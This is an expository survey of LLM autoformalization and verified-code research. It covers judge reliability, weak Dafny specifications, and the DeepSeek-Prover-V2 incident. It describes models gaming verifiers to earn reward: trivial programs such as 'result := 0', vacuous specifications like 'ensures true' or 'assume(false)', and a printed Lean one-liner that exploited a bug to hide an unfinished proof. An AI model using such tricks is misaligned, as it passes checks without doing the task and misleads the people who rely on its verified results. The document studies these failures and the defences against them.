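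On its first try, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that type-checked, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could submit drafts to Lean and read the error messages, 203 type-checked and the judges accepted 127. Lean's feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the judges also rejected 76 that type-checked, up from 9.

Human reviewers confirmed most of these failures. For a version of the system that could also search Mathlib and request drafts from a specialized model, they examined all 67 type-checking statements that the judges had rejected. A majority of reviewers found 54 of them unfaithful, which is 27% of all the statements that type-checked.

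One of the 54 concerned the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The translation is false, although it looks almost literal. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which shows how easily a person can miss such an error.

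*Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to the repair loop. After each draft, the model receives Lean's errors and the judge's critique of how the statement differs from the problem, and the loop ends when both checks pass. The table shows results on 300 competition problems, with a written proof supplied for each and a single prompt for the first draft. The last two columns count only statements that also type-checked.

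| Feedback | Type-checks | Accepted by a separate judge | Accepted by the judge in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| Lean's errors | 96.0% | 74.3% | 73.3% |
| Lean's errors and the judge's critique | 97.3% | 76.3% | 96.3% |

The two judges gave similar scores until one of them was used in the loop. That judge's acceptance rate then rose by 23 points, while the separate judge's rose by only 2 points, or six problems. Some of this difference is expected, because the loop keeps revising until its own judge accepts the output. The comparison still shows why a judge used to select or improve outputs can't also be used to measure the result.

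Lean's error messages produced most of the improvement here, and nearly all the newly type-checking statements were also judged faithful. The written proofs probably helped, since they determine what the statement has to mean. Without the proofs, Lean's feedback raised the type-check rate of the system's four-stage version by 33.7 points but the separate judge's acceptance rate by only 13. Adding the critique gained another 7.6 points.

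### Problems that ask for an answer

Many competition problems ask for an answer, but a Lean theorem has to state a claim. A model that translates "Find the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7" may therefore guess the answer and write it into the theorem. The statement type-checks even if the model writes 3 instead of the correct answer, 2.

Nearly all the problems in Hirtz and colleagues' test were of this kind. When they withheld the proofs and used a single prompt with both kinds of feedback, 70.9% of the statements contained a guessed answer. Among the statements that type-checked, 48.5% of the guesses were wrong. Telling a single-prompt version not to solve the problem reduced guessing only to 63.0%.

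Their main system translates in four stages, the first of which restates the question as a claim that a solution exists. This reduced guessing to 2.7%, but such claims can be too easy to prove. If the problem is to find all real numbers with x² − 4 = 0, a translation might claim that there is a set S containing exactly the numbers that satisfy the equation. A prover can then define S as "the set of all x with x² − 4 = 0" and finish without solving the equation. Hirtz and colleagues suggest asking for a list instead of a set when there are finitely many solutions, because the prover then has to write out 2 and −2.

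Another option is to define the answer with `sorry` and leave the prover to fill it in. But they point out that provers such as AlphaProof (Google DeepMind, 2024) search for a proof without changing the statement or its definitions.

### Faithfulness in current models

Newer models make far fewer of these errors on textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and 94.3% and 96.0% of their first translations type-checked, respectively. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements. Across both models, it rejected 54 translations that type-checked.

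Claude Opus 5.5 (with access to Lean) and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had graded the two models' translations of the same statement differently, although Lean could prove them equivalent.

The true number of errors may be somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The same review process also missed about one error in six in a test on statements that people had already labelled. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training.

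As translations improve, a judge with constant error rates becomes less useful. Let e be the share of type-checking statements that are unfaithful, m the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it wrongly rejects. The share of its rejections that are justified is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If m and f are both 10%, 79% of rejections are justified when 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are justified when 1% of the statements are unfaithful. In the 1% case, a developer who used such a judge for rewards would mostly penalize faithful translations. If the judge tends to reject unusual wording, as GPT-5.2 did here, training would push the model towards conventional translations without making them more accurate.

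### Contradictory hypotheses

Developers can detect some bad statements without comparing them with the original problem. For *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) translated 869,659 competition problems and exercises into Lean to train a theorem prover. Some of the translations had contradictory hypotheses, which made them vacuously true. One assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, which is false for z = 1.

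To find such cases, they kept each statement's hypotheses, replaced its conclusion with `False`, and asked the prover for a proof. A proof shows that the hypotheses contradict each other, so they discarded the statement. The proof for the example above took one line. The test could also have caught the translation in Huang and colleagues' run that had an impossible hypothesis about open sets.

A failed attempt shows much less, because the prover may have missed the contradiction. The test also can't detect wrong statements whose hypotheses are consistent, so it would keep even the theorem `False` with no hypotheses. After this test and a separate filter that removed overly simple statements, 712,073 statements remained, and at least 20% of the model's statements were still incorrect.

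### Wrong statements as practice for a prover

Those incorrect statements could still be useful for training a prover. The *DeepSeek-Prover* pipeline tried to prove each statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped when it found a proof of either one. Every proof that Lean accepted went into the training data, even if the statement was a mistranslation.

If the translator wrongly guesses that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, the prover can show that it doesn't. The proof is valid, although it doesn't prove the fact that the problem asked about. A prover's task is to prove the statement it is given, so a mistranslation can still provide a correct example of that task. Training a translator on the same statement would teach it to make the same mistake.

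Some wrong statements give the prover nothing to learn from. According to the paper, the search keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. Without its second hypothesis, the earlier theorem about even numbers is true for some numbers and false for others, so neither it nor its negated version has a proof. Vacuous statements have the opposite problem, because both versions follow from the contradiction in their hypotheses. The prover would learn to look for contradictions instead of proving the claim, so there is good reason to remove these statements first.

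The pipeline repeated translation, filtering, proving and retraining until the gains became small. The final prover solved 46.3% of miniF2F's test problems with 64 attempts each, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4. That result comes from the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the mistranslated statements contributed.

Practice of this kind also depends on varied statements. A translator trained only to produce statements that type-check, like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment, would supply the theorem `False` again and again. The prover could disprove it in one step and would have nothing more to learn.

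## Experiments that reward programs for meeting weak specifications

A program verifier checks much more than form, because it tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input. A do-nothing function can't pass if the specification describes the task well. If the specification is weak, passing is little evidence that the program does the task, and a model can earn full reward by writing a function that just returns zero.

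### What a pass from Dafny guarantees

Most of these experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions and postconditions. Preconditions, marked `requires`, limit the inputs that a method has to handle. Postconditions, marked `ensures`, are claims about the result that must hold for all of those inputs. The method below should return the largest number in an array:

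```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The precondition rules out empty arrays, and the postcondition requires the result `m` to be at least as large as every element. Dafny turns the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. It also checks that loops end and that the program never reads past the end of an array. If the code has loops, whoever writes it usually has to give the solver loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through the loop.

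If the proof succeeds, the postcondition holds for every allowed input, including inputs that no test would have covered. But this postcondition does not require `m` to be an element of the array, so for [3, 1, 2] it permits 100 as well as 3. Adding `ensures m in a[..]`, which requires the result to come from the array, leaves 3 as the only permitted result.

### Tasks that a constant can solve

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs. The 618 training prompts and 265 held-out prompts came from APPS problems translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained the problem in words, a fixed specification and an empty method to fill in, and some also included helper functions.

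A program earned 1.0 if it verified, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 otherwise. Training used a variant of GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The scoring software also gave 0 to any answer that changed the specification or used Dafny's commands for skipping a proof, which blocked the most obvious ways to cheat.

The average held-out reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, then slipped to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on training prompts reached 0.752. These averages include the credit for building, so they are not the share of programs that verified. At step 430, that share was between 53% (if all the other programs built) and 58% (if none did). The starting value of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of programs verified, or that 22% built and none verified.

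The software had logged the model's answers to the five held-out prompts at each checkpoint, and Tan read them to find out what the model was doing. The answers had become very short and barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. One prompt, about packing cowbells, had a single postcondition, `ensures result >= 0`, which required only that the result not be negative. The model's whole answer was `result := 0`, which passed verification.

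In another prompt, the task was to compute the remaining area of a farm. The postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function that the prompt defined as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model generated `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`.

The cowbell program is wrong for almost any real input, but the farm program returns the right area if the helper's formula is right. A leaked answer can therefore still lead to a good program, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the model can work out an algorithm. Training on that score mostly reinforces copying a name from the specification.

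Five prompts are enough to show that these shortcuts earned reward, but too few to show how much of the rise came from them. The filter Tan applied next gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the benchmark's Dafny tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the specification captured the problem, and how much of the solution it leaked. Only 196 of 677 APPS tasks (29%) passed, compared with 58% of tasks from other sources. Weak or leaking specifications were therefore probably common in the first run, although the filter also removed tasks for being too easy.

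*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the source of the tasks, gives a similar example in Lean and in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The task is to compute the convolution of two lists, but the specification constrains only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass.

Whether `result := 0` is a bad training example depends on the task. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model learns by writing programs for specifications that the system itself proposes. The specification is the whole task, so a weak one is an easy exercise, like a mistranslated theorem given to a prover. Tan's prompts, by contrast, also described the problem in words, and when the specification was weak, the model could ignore that description and still be rewarded.

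### Training on the filtered tasks

The filter left 1,149 tasks, 919 of them for training. Tan trained a new copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on these, again with a single attempt per answer. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The reward on training prompts also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Harder tasks also produce more groups in which every answer fails, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

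Besides the change to the weak specifications, the new tasks came from the whole benchmark instead of only APPS, and the model had to write its answers as JSON. The drop from 0.539 to 0.097 therefore doesn't measure how much of the first run's score came from shortcuts.

The thesis's abstract describes the final 0.097 as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but it is again an average reward. If this run also gave 0.1 for building, a model that built 97% of its programs and verified none would get the same score. The peak of 0.247 is more informative, because reaching it requires at least 16% of programs to verify.

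Tan then let a larger model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, try each task up to four times and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. Verifying on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. An attempt that built but did not verify still earned 0.1, and the penalty for tampering with the specification was now 0.5. The table gives approximate results on held-out tasks.

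| Measure | Before training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with unreadable JSON | 70% | 1–2% |
| Attempts that built | 5% | 67% |
| Attempts that verified | 1–2% | 10% |
| Tasks verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 31.1% |

The last row is about three times the one above it because a success ends the task, while a failure usually uses all four attempts. Most of the improvement was in form. By the end, only about 15% of attempts that built also verified, compared with 20% to 40% at the start, so building had become weaker evidence of a proof. Shojaee and colleagues' compile reward had a similar effect on exact matches.

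The model rarely used the error messages to repair a proof. Of 800 logged training trajectories, each the full series of attempts at one task, 558 began with a failure. Only 14 of those later passed verification, while 293 (52.5%) degenerated into empty or nearly empty edits. In one case, the model first wrote a real loop but could not prove its invariant. Its second attempt was an empty body, `{}`, and its third and fourth contained no code.

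The credit for building may explain the second attempt, which built and earned 0.1, but not the last two, which failed to build. Some repairs did succeed. For example, the model found a stronger invariant for a maximum function on its fourth attempt.

The two runs on filtered tasks are not a controlled comparison, because the second used a larger model, different training software, a different reward and three more attempts per task. Tan therefore treats the higher score as a promising sign for the whole setup, not as a measure of what the error messages contributed.

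### Credit for partial proofs

Rewarding models for passing a verifier has worked much better when people wrote the specifications and partial credit depended on the proof. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of several sizes on DafnyBench, a collection of programs that people wrote and verified. The model received the specification and had to write both the code and the proof, and it could consult a live verifier as it worked.

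Their reward replaces credit for building with credit for proof obligations, the separate facts that the verifier has to prove, including each postcondition, the safety of each array access and the termination of each loop. Before an attempt starts, the software counts the obligations of each kind that the task requires, so a model can't gain by adding an easy one, such as a loop invariant that is just `true`. If a task requires N obligations of one kind and the verifier reports e failures, the credit for that kind is (N − e)/N, with a minimum of zero. The score is a weighted average over the kinds, from 0 to 1, with the most weight on postconditions.

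A complete proof adds 2 to the score. Changing the specification subtracts 1 and loses that bonus, and assuming something the program was supposed to prove subtracts 3. A dishonest pass therefore always scores below an honest partial attempt.

A trivial program can earn partial credit. One task is to find the first position of a number in an array, or return the array's length if the number is absent. It has three postconditions: the result is in range, a result inside the array points to the number, and no earlier element equals it. A program that always returns 0 violates only the second, so it would earn two thirds of the credit for postconditions. If these were the only obligations, a complete proof would earn 3. A real attempt would earn more on average than the trivial program once it succeeded 22% of the time, even if its failures earned nothing.

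The models were already well above that level. The held-out verification rate on DafnyBench rose from 66.1% before training to 93.5% after, compared with 71.0% after training with a reward that only distinguished pass from fail. About five points of the gain came from adding a second model, trained only to write proofs, that could complete the first model's work.

The best evidence that correctness improved comes from another benchmark, SWE-Proof, which pairs real bug reports from Python projects with formal models of the required behaviour. When the agent also had to submit a fix for the actual project, the share of fixes that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Verification reached 100% in the version that did not require a fix, so even with detailed specifications, a proof about a formal model does not guarantee a working repair.

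### Models that write their own specifications

A model that writes both the program and its specification can pass verification by weakening the specification. The postcondition `ensures true` holds whatever a method returns, so the verifier can't reject a method for violating it. The precondition `requires false` has the same effect because it rules out every input, leaving no case in which the method could fail.

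Selection can spread such shortcuts even when nobody updates the model. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs into Verus and used the verified translations as examples in later prompts. When they removed the stage that screened translations, one program containing `assume(false)` became an example. That command tells the verifier to assume a contradiction, so any program passes. With this example in its prompts, the model soon used the command in nearly every program. After the researchers blocked it, trivial specifications and other loopholes appeared.

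They screen specifications partly by prompting the model for the simplest program that meets each one, such as a program that returns an empty array. If that program passes verification, the system discards the specification. The same test would have caught Tan's cowbell task.

In *Re:Form* (unrelated to the ReForm autoformalizer), Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) observed the same problem during reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen2.5 models finished Dafny code and trained them to add specifications and invariants, rewarding output that compiled and verified. The verification rate rose, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference kept falling. The models left out claims that were hard to prove and added trivial ones such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. Others ended in `|| true` ("or true"), which makes any claim hold.

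They fixed this with an extra reward that required two proofs:

- The new precondition allows every input that the reference allows.
- On those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

Both requirements are necessary. Without the first, a model could use the precondition `requires false` to verify even `ensures false`, which implies every other postcondition. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate. Yan and colleagues later examined 115 failures of a model trained this way and found that only four had trivial specifications. Another 60 had weak specifications, and Dafny could not prove the remaining 51.

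### Testing whether a specification is strong enough

A reference specification may itself be weak, and a reward based on it stops improving the model once the model's specifications are as strong as the reference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use tests instead in *SpecRL*. They run the program on an input, record the result, and ask a language model for plausible wrong results. For a maximum function and the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong results include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A good specification rejects all of them, but the one at the start of this section rejects 3 and accepts 14 and 100.

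They call the share of wrong results that a specification rejects its completeness. Their reward has four parts, and a specification has to pass each stage to reach the next:

- 0.05 if the software can extract Dafny code from the answer
- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if it verifies
- up to 0.50 in proportion to completeness

Trivial specifications such as `ensures true` receive a total reward of zero. Without this rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a useful specification that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20.

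The rule doesn't remove the incentive to write weak specifications. A nearly trivial specification that always verifies still earns at least 0.50. An ambitious one that would reject every wrong result earns 1.0 if it verifies and 0.20 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is higher than the weak one's only if its chance of verifying is above 37.5%.

Huang and colleagues trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with one part of the reward removed, to find out what each part contributes. They tested all versions on 232 long Dafny programs outside the training set, sampling eight answers per program. The table gives the average results for a single answer.

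| Training | Completeness | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.80% | 1.72% |
| Full reward | 22.24% | 4.42% |
| No tests | 19.11% | lower than with the full reward |
| No verification | 29.42% | lower than with fine-tuning only |

Without the verification stage, the model's specifications rejected more wrong results than in any other setup, but they no longer had to be true of the program. In the extreme case, `ensures false` passes a test for weakness because it rejects every result, including the right one. Verification rules out this specification.

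The completeness scores include specifications that failed to verify. Only 4.42% of the fully trained model's answers verified, so verified answers can account for at most 4.42 points of the model's completeness score of 22.24.

Removing the tests did not lower completeness below its level before reinforcement learning, whereas Yan and colleagues saw a decline. The zero reward for trivial specifications may have prevented a similar decline here, although the two papers also measure quality differently.

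The tests helped a 7-billion-parameter model more, raising its completeness from 18.15% to 24.30%. With a reward based on reference specifications, similar to the one in *Re:Form*, its completeness was 17.58%.

A reference specification can hold a model back, as in the case of a method that searches a list for a name and returns whether it found it. The reference required only that a matching item exist whenever the method returned true, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The reference rejected only two of eight wrong results. The model trained against references added the reverse condition, but only for the first item in the list. Its specification rejected five of the wrong results and earned full reward because it was stronger than the reference. The model trained with tests wrote a specification that covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

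*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) also exposes weak specifications, by requiring Dafny to prove each test case's expected result from the method's specification. The proof fails if, for example, a search method's postcondition also permits positions outside the array.

SpecRL uses a limited number of tests, so a specification can reject all of them and still be too weak. The tests also compare the specification with the existing program, not with what its author intended. If a bug makes a maximum function ignore the last element, a specification that describes the buggy behavior exactly would get a perfect score.

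### How often verified specifications are weak

Blatantly trivial specifications are a small part of the problem in current systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*VerusEval*, 2026) ran four existing workflows with five language models on 762 Rust tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the resulting programs with their specifications. Only 104 of these (1.5%) had a precondition that was always false or a postcondition that was always true, but 1,672 (23.6%) failed tests with specific inputs and outputs. Only 42.3% passed every check, including a comparison with a reference.

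In one accepted example, the task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9].

The 42.3% probably understates quality. More than half of the flagged programs failed only the comparison with the reference, which counts against the specification whenever the verifier fails to find a proof. Wang and colleagues also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious references they reviewed.

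Acceptance rates can rank systems in the wrong order. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow had 77.0% of its programs accepted and StarVerus 73.4%. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's specifications had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

A program can also pass verification with no postcondition at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its answers to HumanEval, and 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (`ensures` clause). The example in the system's prompt had none either, so the model was probably following the example. Even so, 92.6% of all the answers passed HumanEval's basic tests. The model was writing mostly correct code, but verification had almost nothing to do with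 that. If training rewarded verification and the postconditions were still missing, nothing would stop a model from drifting towards empty programs.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires at least one postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. An early draft had produced the same pair as Tan's run, `ensures result >= 0` with `result := 0`, although nobody had trained the model on verification. With the requirement in place, 11.5% of fully verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Of 1,316 programs for the second set that were verified and passed the tests, only 40.7% also passed every check of the specification and proof.

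Newer models' mistakes can be hard to spot. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify that paired numbers share no common factor above 1, but it required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in Lean, o4-mini wrote a postcondition that failed to forbid leading zeros. Neither specification is trivial, so a rule against `ensures true` would accept both. A developer would need tests to catch them, such as the pair (3, 6) for the first.

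## Audits and incident reports of proofs that Lean accepted

A report that Lean accepted a proof can mislead in two ways. The software around Lean may report success even though Lean never checked a complete proof. Or the proof may be sound, but the formal statement may differ from the intended question, as with the weak specifications for programs. Stricter checking software fixes only the first problem. Both problems occurred with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025.

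### A missing proof that raised no warning

The prover came in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the first version of their paper *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that the large model had solved 49 of 658 problems from PutnamBench, and that the small model had solved 13 problems that the large one had not. The small model's proofs often used Lean's functions for cardinals, which are numbers that can describe infinite as well as finite sizes. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had acquired through reinforcement learning, and printed two of the proofs.

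Jiang (2025) started a discussion of the model, titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's chat server. A day later, Wang Jingting pointed out there that both printed proofs relied on `apply?`. This command searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. If it finds none, it lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`. This works for a person using an editor, who wants suggestions and can see that the step is unfinished.

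One of the two problems concerns an n-by-n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that if a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof turns ab into a cardinal, uses `apply?` to claim that this is at most n, and turns the result back into an ordinary number. That claim is all that the proof had to establish, and the proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

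Lean normally warns that such a proof contains `sorry`. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a bug could hide the warning. Lean sorts types into levels called universes to avoid logical paradoxes, and the cardinal functions left one of these levels undetermined. That is an error, and it made Lean drop the theorem before its kernel had checked it. But `apply?` had suppressed later messages, so Lean printed neither the error nor the warning about `sorry`. Thomas Zhu reduced the trick to a single line:

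```lean
theorem f : False := by have := Type*; apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 processed this "proof" of a contradiction without reporting an error. The kernel never received the theorem, so it was not at fault, and any later attempt to use `f` failed. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Participants in Jiang's thread reproduced it in versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues give 4.20.0 as the first version with the fix.

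The community also checked the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released and found one more false proof. The problem was to show that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the model had used `apply?` in place of a proof of that inequality. The problem belonged to the validation half of miniF2F, so the paper's main result, 88.9% on the test half, did not change.

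George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the large model's 49 solutions with stricter software. All of them passed, so the widely discussed bug had not affected the PutnamBench result. He then compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two contained mistakes that made them much easier. Correcting these mistakes lowered the count to 47, the figure that *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a later prover, uses for comparison.

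DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to messages in Jiang's thread that August, the new text acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It also describes a model exploiting contradictory hypotheses in a combinatorics problem.

### Stricter checks

DeepSeek seems to have treated the absence of error messages as success. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, explained that its checking software relied on Lean's warning messages, and expected the new version to use the same method. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, considered which standard checks would have exposed the false proofs:

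| Check | Would it have caught the false proofs? |
|---|---|
| Compile all the proofs as a project | No, because Lean 4.9.0 printed no error |
| List the axioms that each theorem depends on | Yes, because Lean would reply that the theorem does not exist |
| Run every exported proof through the kernel again | Not by itself, because Lean never exported the false theorems |
| Compare the results with a list of the required theorems | Yes, because the theorem would be missing |

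The checks that work confirm that a theorem with the right name and statement exists, that the kernel has checked it, and that it depends only on Lean's standard axioms. A check that looks only for errors or warnings fails whenever something suppresses them. Searching the two printed proofs for the word `sorry` would have failed too, because `apply?` added the placeholder without the word appearing in their text.

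Listing the axioms can also fail. While investigating the incident, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19 that made the command report no axioms for a theorem whose proof was `sorry`. Compiling that file still produced an error, so using both checks would have caught the `sorry`.

A model that can write text before the theorem can also change what the theorem means. In an example from Jiang's thread, David Xu redefined the square root symbol so that it returned its input unchanged, and then proved that the square root of 2 is 2. The proof is valid, but only for the new meaning. A tool called SafeVerify caught this by comparing the theorem's compiled statement with one from a trusted file. It also found DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof, reporting that the submission did not contain the required theorem.

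Benchmark files can accidentally create a similar loophole. They usually have `sorry` where the proof should go, but as Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, Lean then lets later code cite the statement as if it were proved. If a prover works in an environment that includes the file, it can "prove" the problem by citing the unproved original. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement is well-formed without letting later code cite it.

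They also warn against `native_decide`, which settles a claim by running compiled code. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have made it possible to prove `False` this way. The Lean community's comparator tool allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects `native_decide`.

### Training and repeated attempts

The false proofs could have come from training that rewarded the trick, or from an evaluation that picked out rare accidents. Evaluation alone can produce such results, because DeepSeek's PutnamBench evaluation allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if Lean accepted any of them. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the bug, the chance of at least one false success in 1,024 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%.

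The small model's scores suggest that the trick was more common than that. Both versions could write a proof immediately or reason in ordinary language first. The table shows their original results with 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Model | Reasons first | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | No | 24.7% | 23 of 658 |
| 7 billion parameters | Yes | 29.6% | 11 of 658 |
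| 671 billion parameters | No | 31.2% | 16 of 658 |
| 671 billion parameters | Yes | 37.1% | 49 of 658 |

On ProofNet, the larger model did better than the small one, and reasoning first improved results. On PutnamBench, the small model solved more than twice as many problems without reasoning as with it, and it also beat the large model without reasoning. The false proofs came from the small model when it worked without reasoning. Its unexpected advantage on a single benchmark was therefore a warning sign, but Ren and colleagues took it for a new ability.

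The false miniF2F proof gives more direct evidence about training. The validation problems were part of the training material, and the first version of the paper lists where their solutions came from. Of the 222 solutions, 220 came from the training process, in which a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the steps of larger proofs. The other two came from later attempts by the large model, and both were for AIME problems. The false proof is for a problem in a different category, so if the paper's accounting is right, it must be one of the 220.

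In that process, Ren and colleagues had the current prover attempt problems left unsolved in earlier rounds, and added every proof that Lean accepted to the next round's training data. The false proof was still among the released solutions when the project ended, so it very probably went into the training data. A participant in Jiang's thread suspected that the large model had written it, partly because the revised paper lowers that model's count in the relevant category from 18 to 17, but the original accounting suggests that the small prover wrote it.

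Retrying only the unsolved problems makes this kind of error more likely. Easy problems leave the pool early because the prover can find real proofs of them. The prover keeps attempting the rest, and for some of those, only a false proof can pass.

Both models were also trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, in groups of 32 proofs with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise. If one false proof passes and the other 31 attempts fail, GRPO's normalization gives the false proof a weight of √31, or about +5.6, and each failed attempt about −0.2. On a problem the model cannot solve, this strongly reinforces the trick. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the reward came from the same weak check, but the paper describes no other check.

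If training did reward the trick, the model still did not use it widely. Jason Rute wondered in the thread why the model did not use `apply?` everywhere, since the trick works on any problem. Someone replied that training had stopped before the model's outputs collapsed into a single pattern. That fits Rad and colleagues' equations, in which an output spreads slowly under GRPO while it is rare. Ren and colleagues had also chosen reinforcement learning problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so genuine proofs could earn the reward too.

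A weak check does more lasting damage in training than in evaluation. Tsoukalas could check the 49 saved proofs a month later and correct the score, but rechecking proofs can't correct a trained model, because the false ones have already changed its parameters. A reply to Rute's summary therefore recommends that developers use the safest available check during training, even if it slows training down. The slowdown need not be large on hard problems, since only the few proofs that pass a quick check need the slow one.

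### Faulty statements in benchmarks

Checking proofs would not have revealed that the two PutnamBench statements were too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs that scan formal statements for common mistakes, such as dividing by a number that may be zero, and try to find counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses.

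The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 (399 in one passage) came with a certificate that a computer can check. These totals cover 13 benchmark versions, counting corrected copies, translations and subsets of the same benchmark separately. Two of the miniF2F versions contain exactly the same statements, divided differently into training and test problems. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark version | Problems | Findings | Certified |
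|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later revision of the same version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most findings are warnings that may be harmless. People labelled 55 of the warnings for ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover, and found that 42 were real and 13 were false alarms. The raw count of findings is a poor measure of how many faults a benchmark has. Of the two related versions of miniF2F, the later one has more findings but fewer certified faults.

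Not all of the 398 certified faults are false or vacuous statements. Half seem to be places where a ProverBench file declares an axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof. The paper's example, that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, is true because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. The fault is that a prover could cite such a claim instead of proving it.

The vacuous combinatorics statement mentioned near the start came from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem involves an infinite sequence of letters with minimal period N, meaning that no shorter shift leaves the sequence unchanged. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period, but it didn't exclude zero, and shifting a sequence by zero places always leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and a prover needs only a few lines of Lean to exploit this.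 DeepSeek's revised paper describes its model doing so. Requiring the shorter period to be greater than zero fixes the error.

A statement can also be consistent but too weak. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is one whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group, and proving that one of them is normal takes some argument. The Lean version left out the requirements that p be prime and divide 312. A prover can then choose p = 1 and use the subgroup containing only the identity element as the Sylow subgroup, which is normal in every group.

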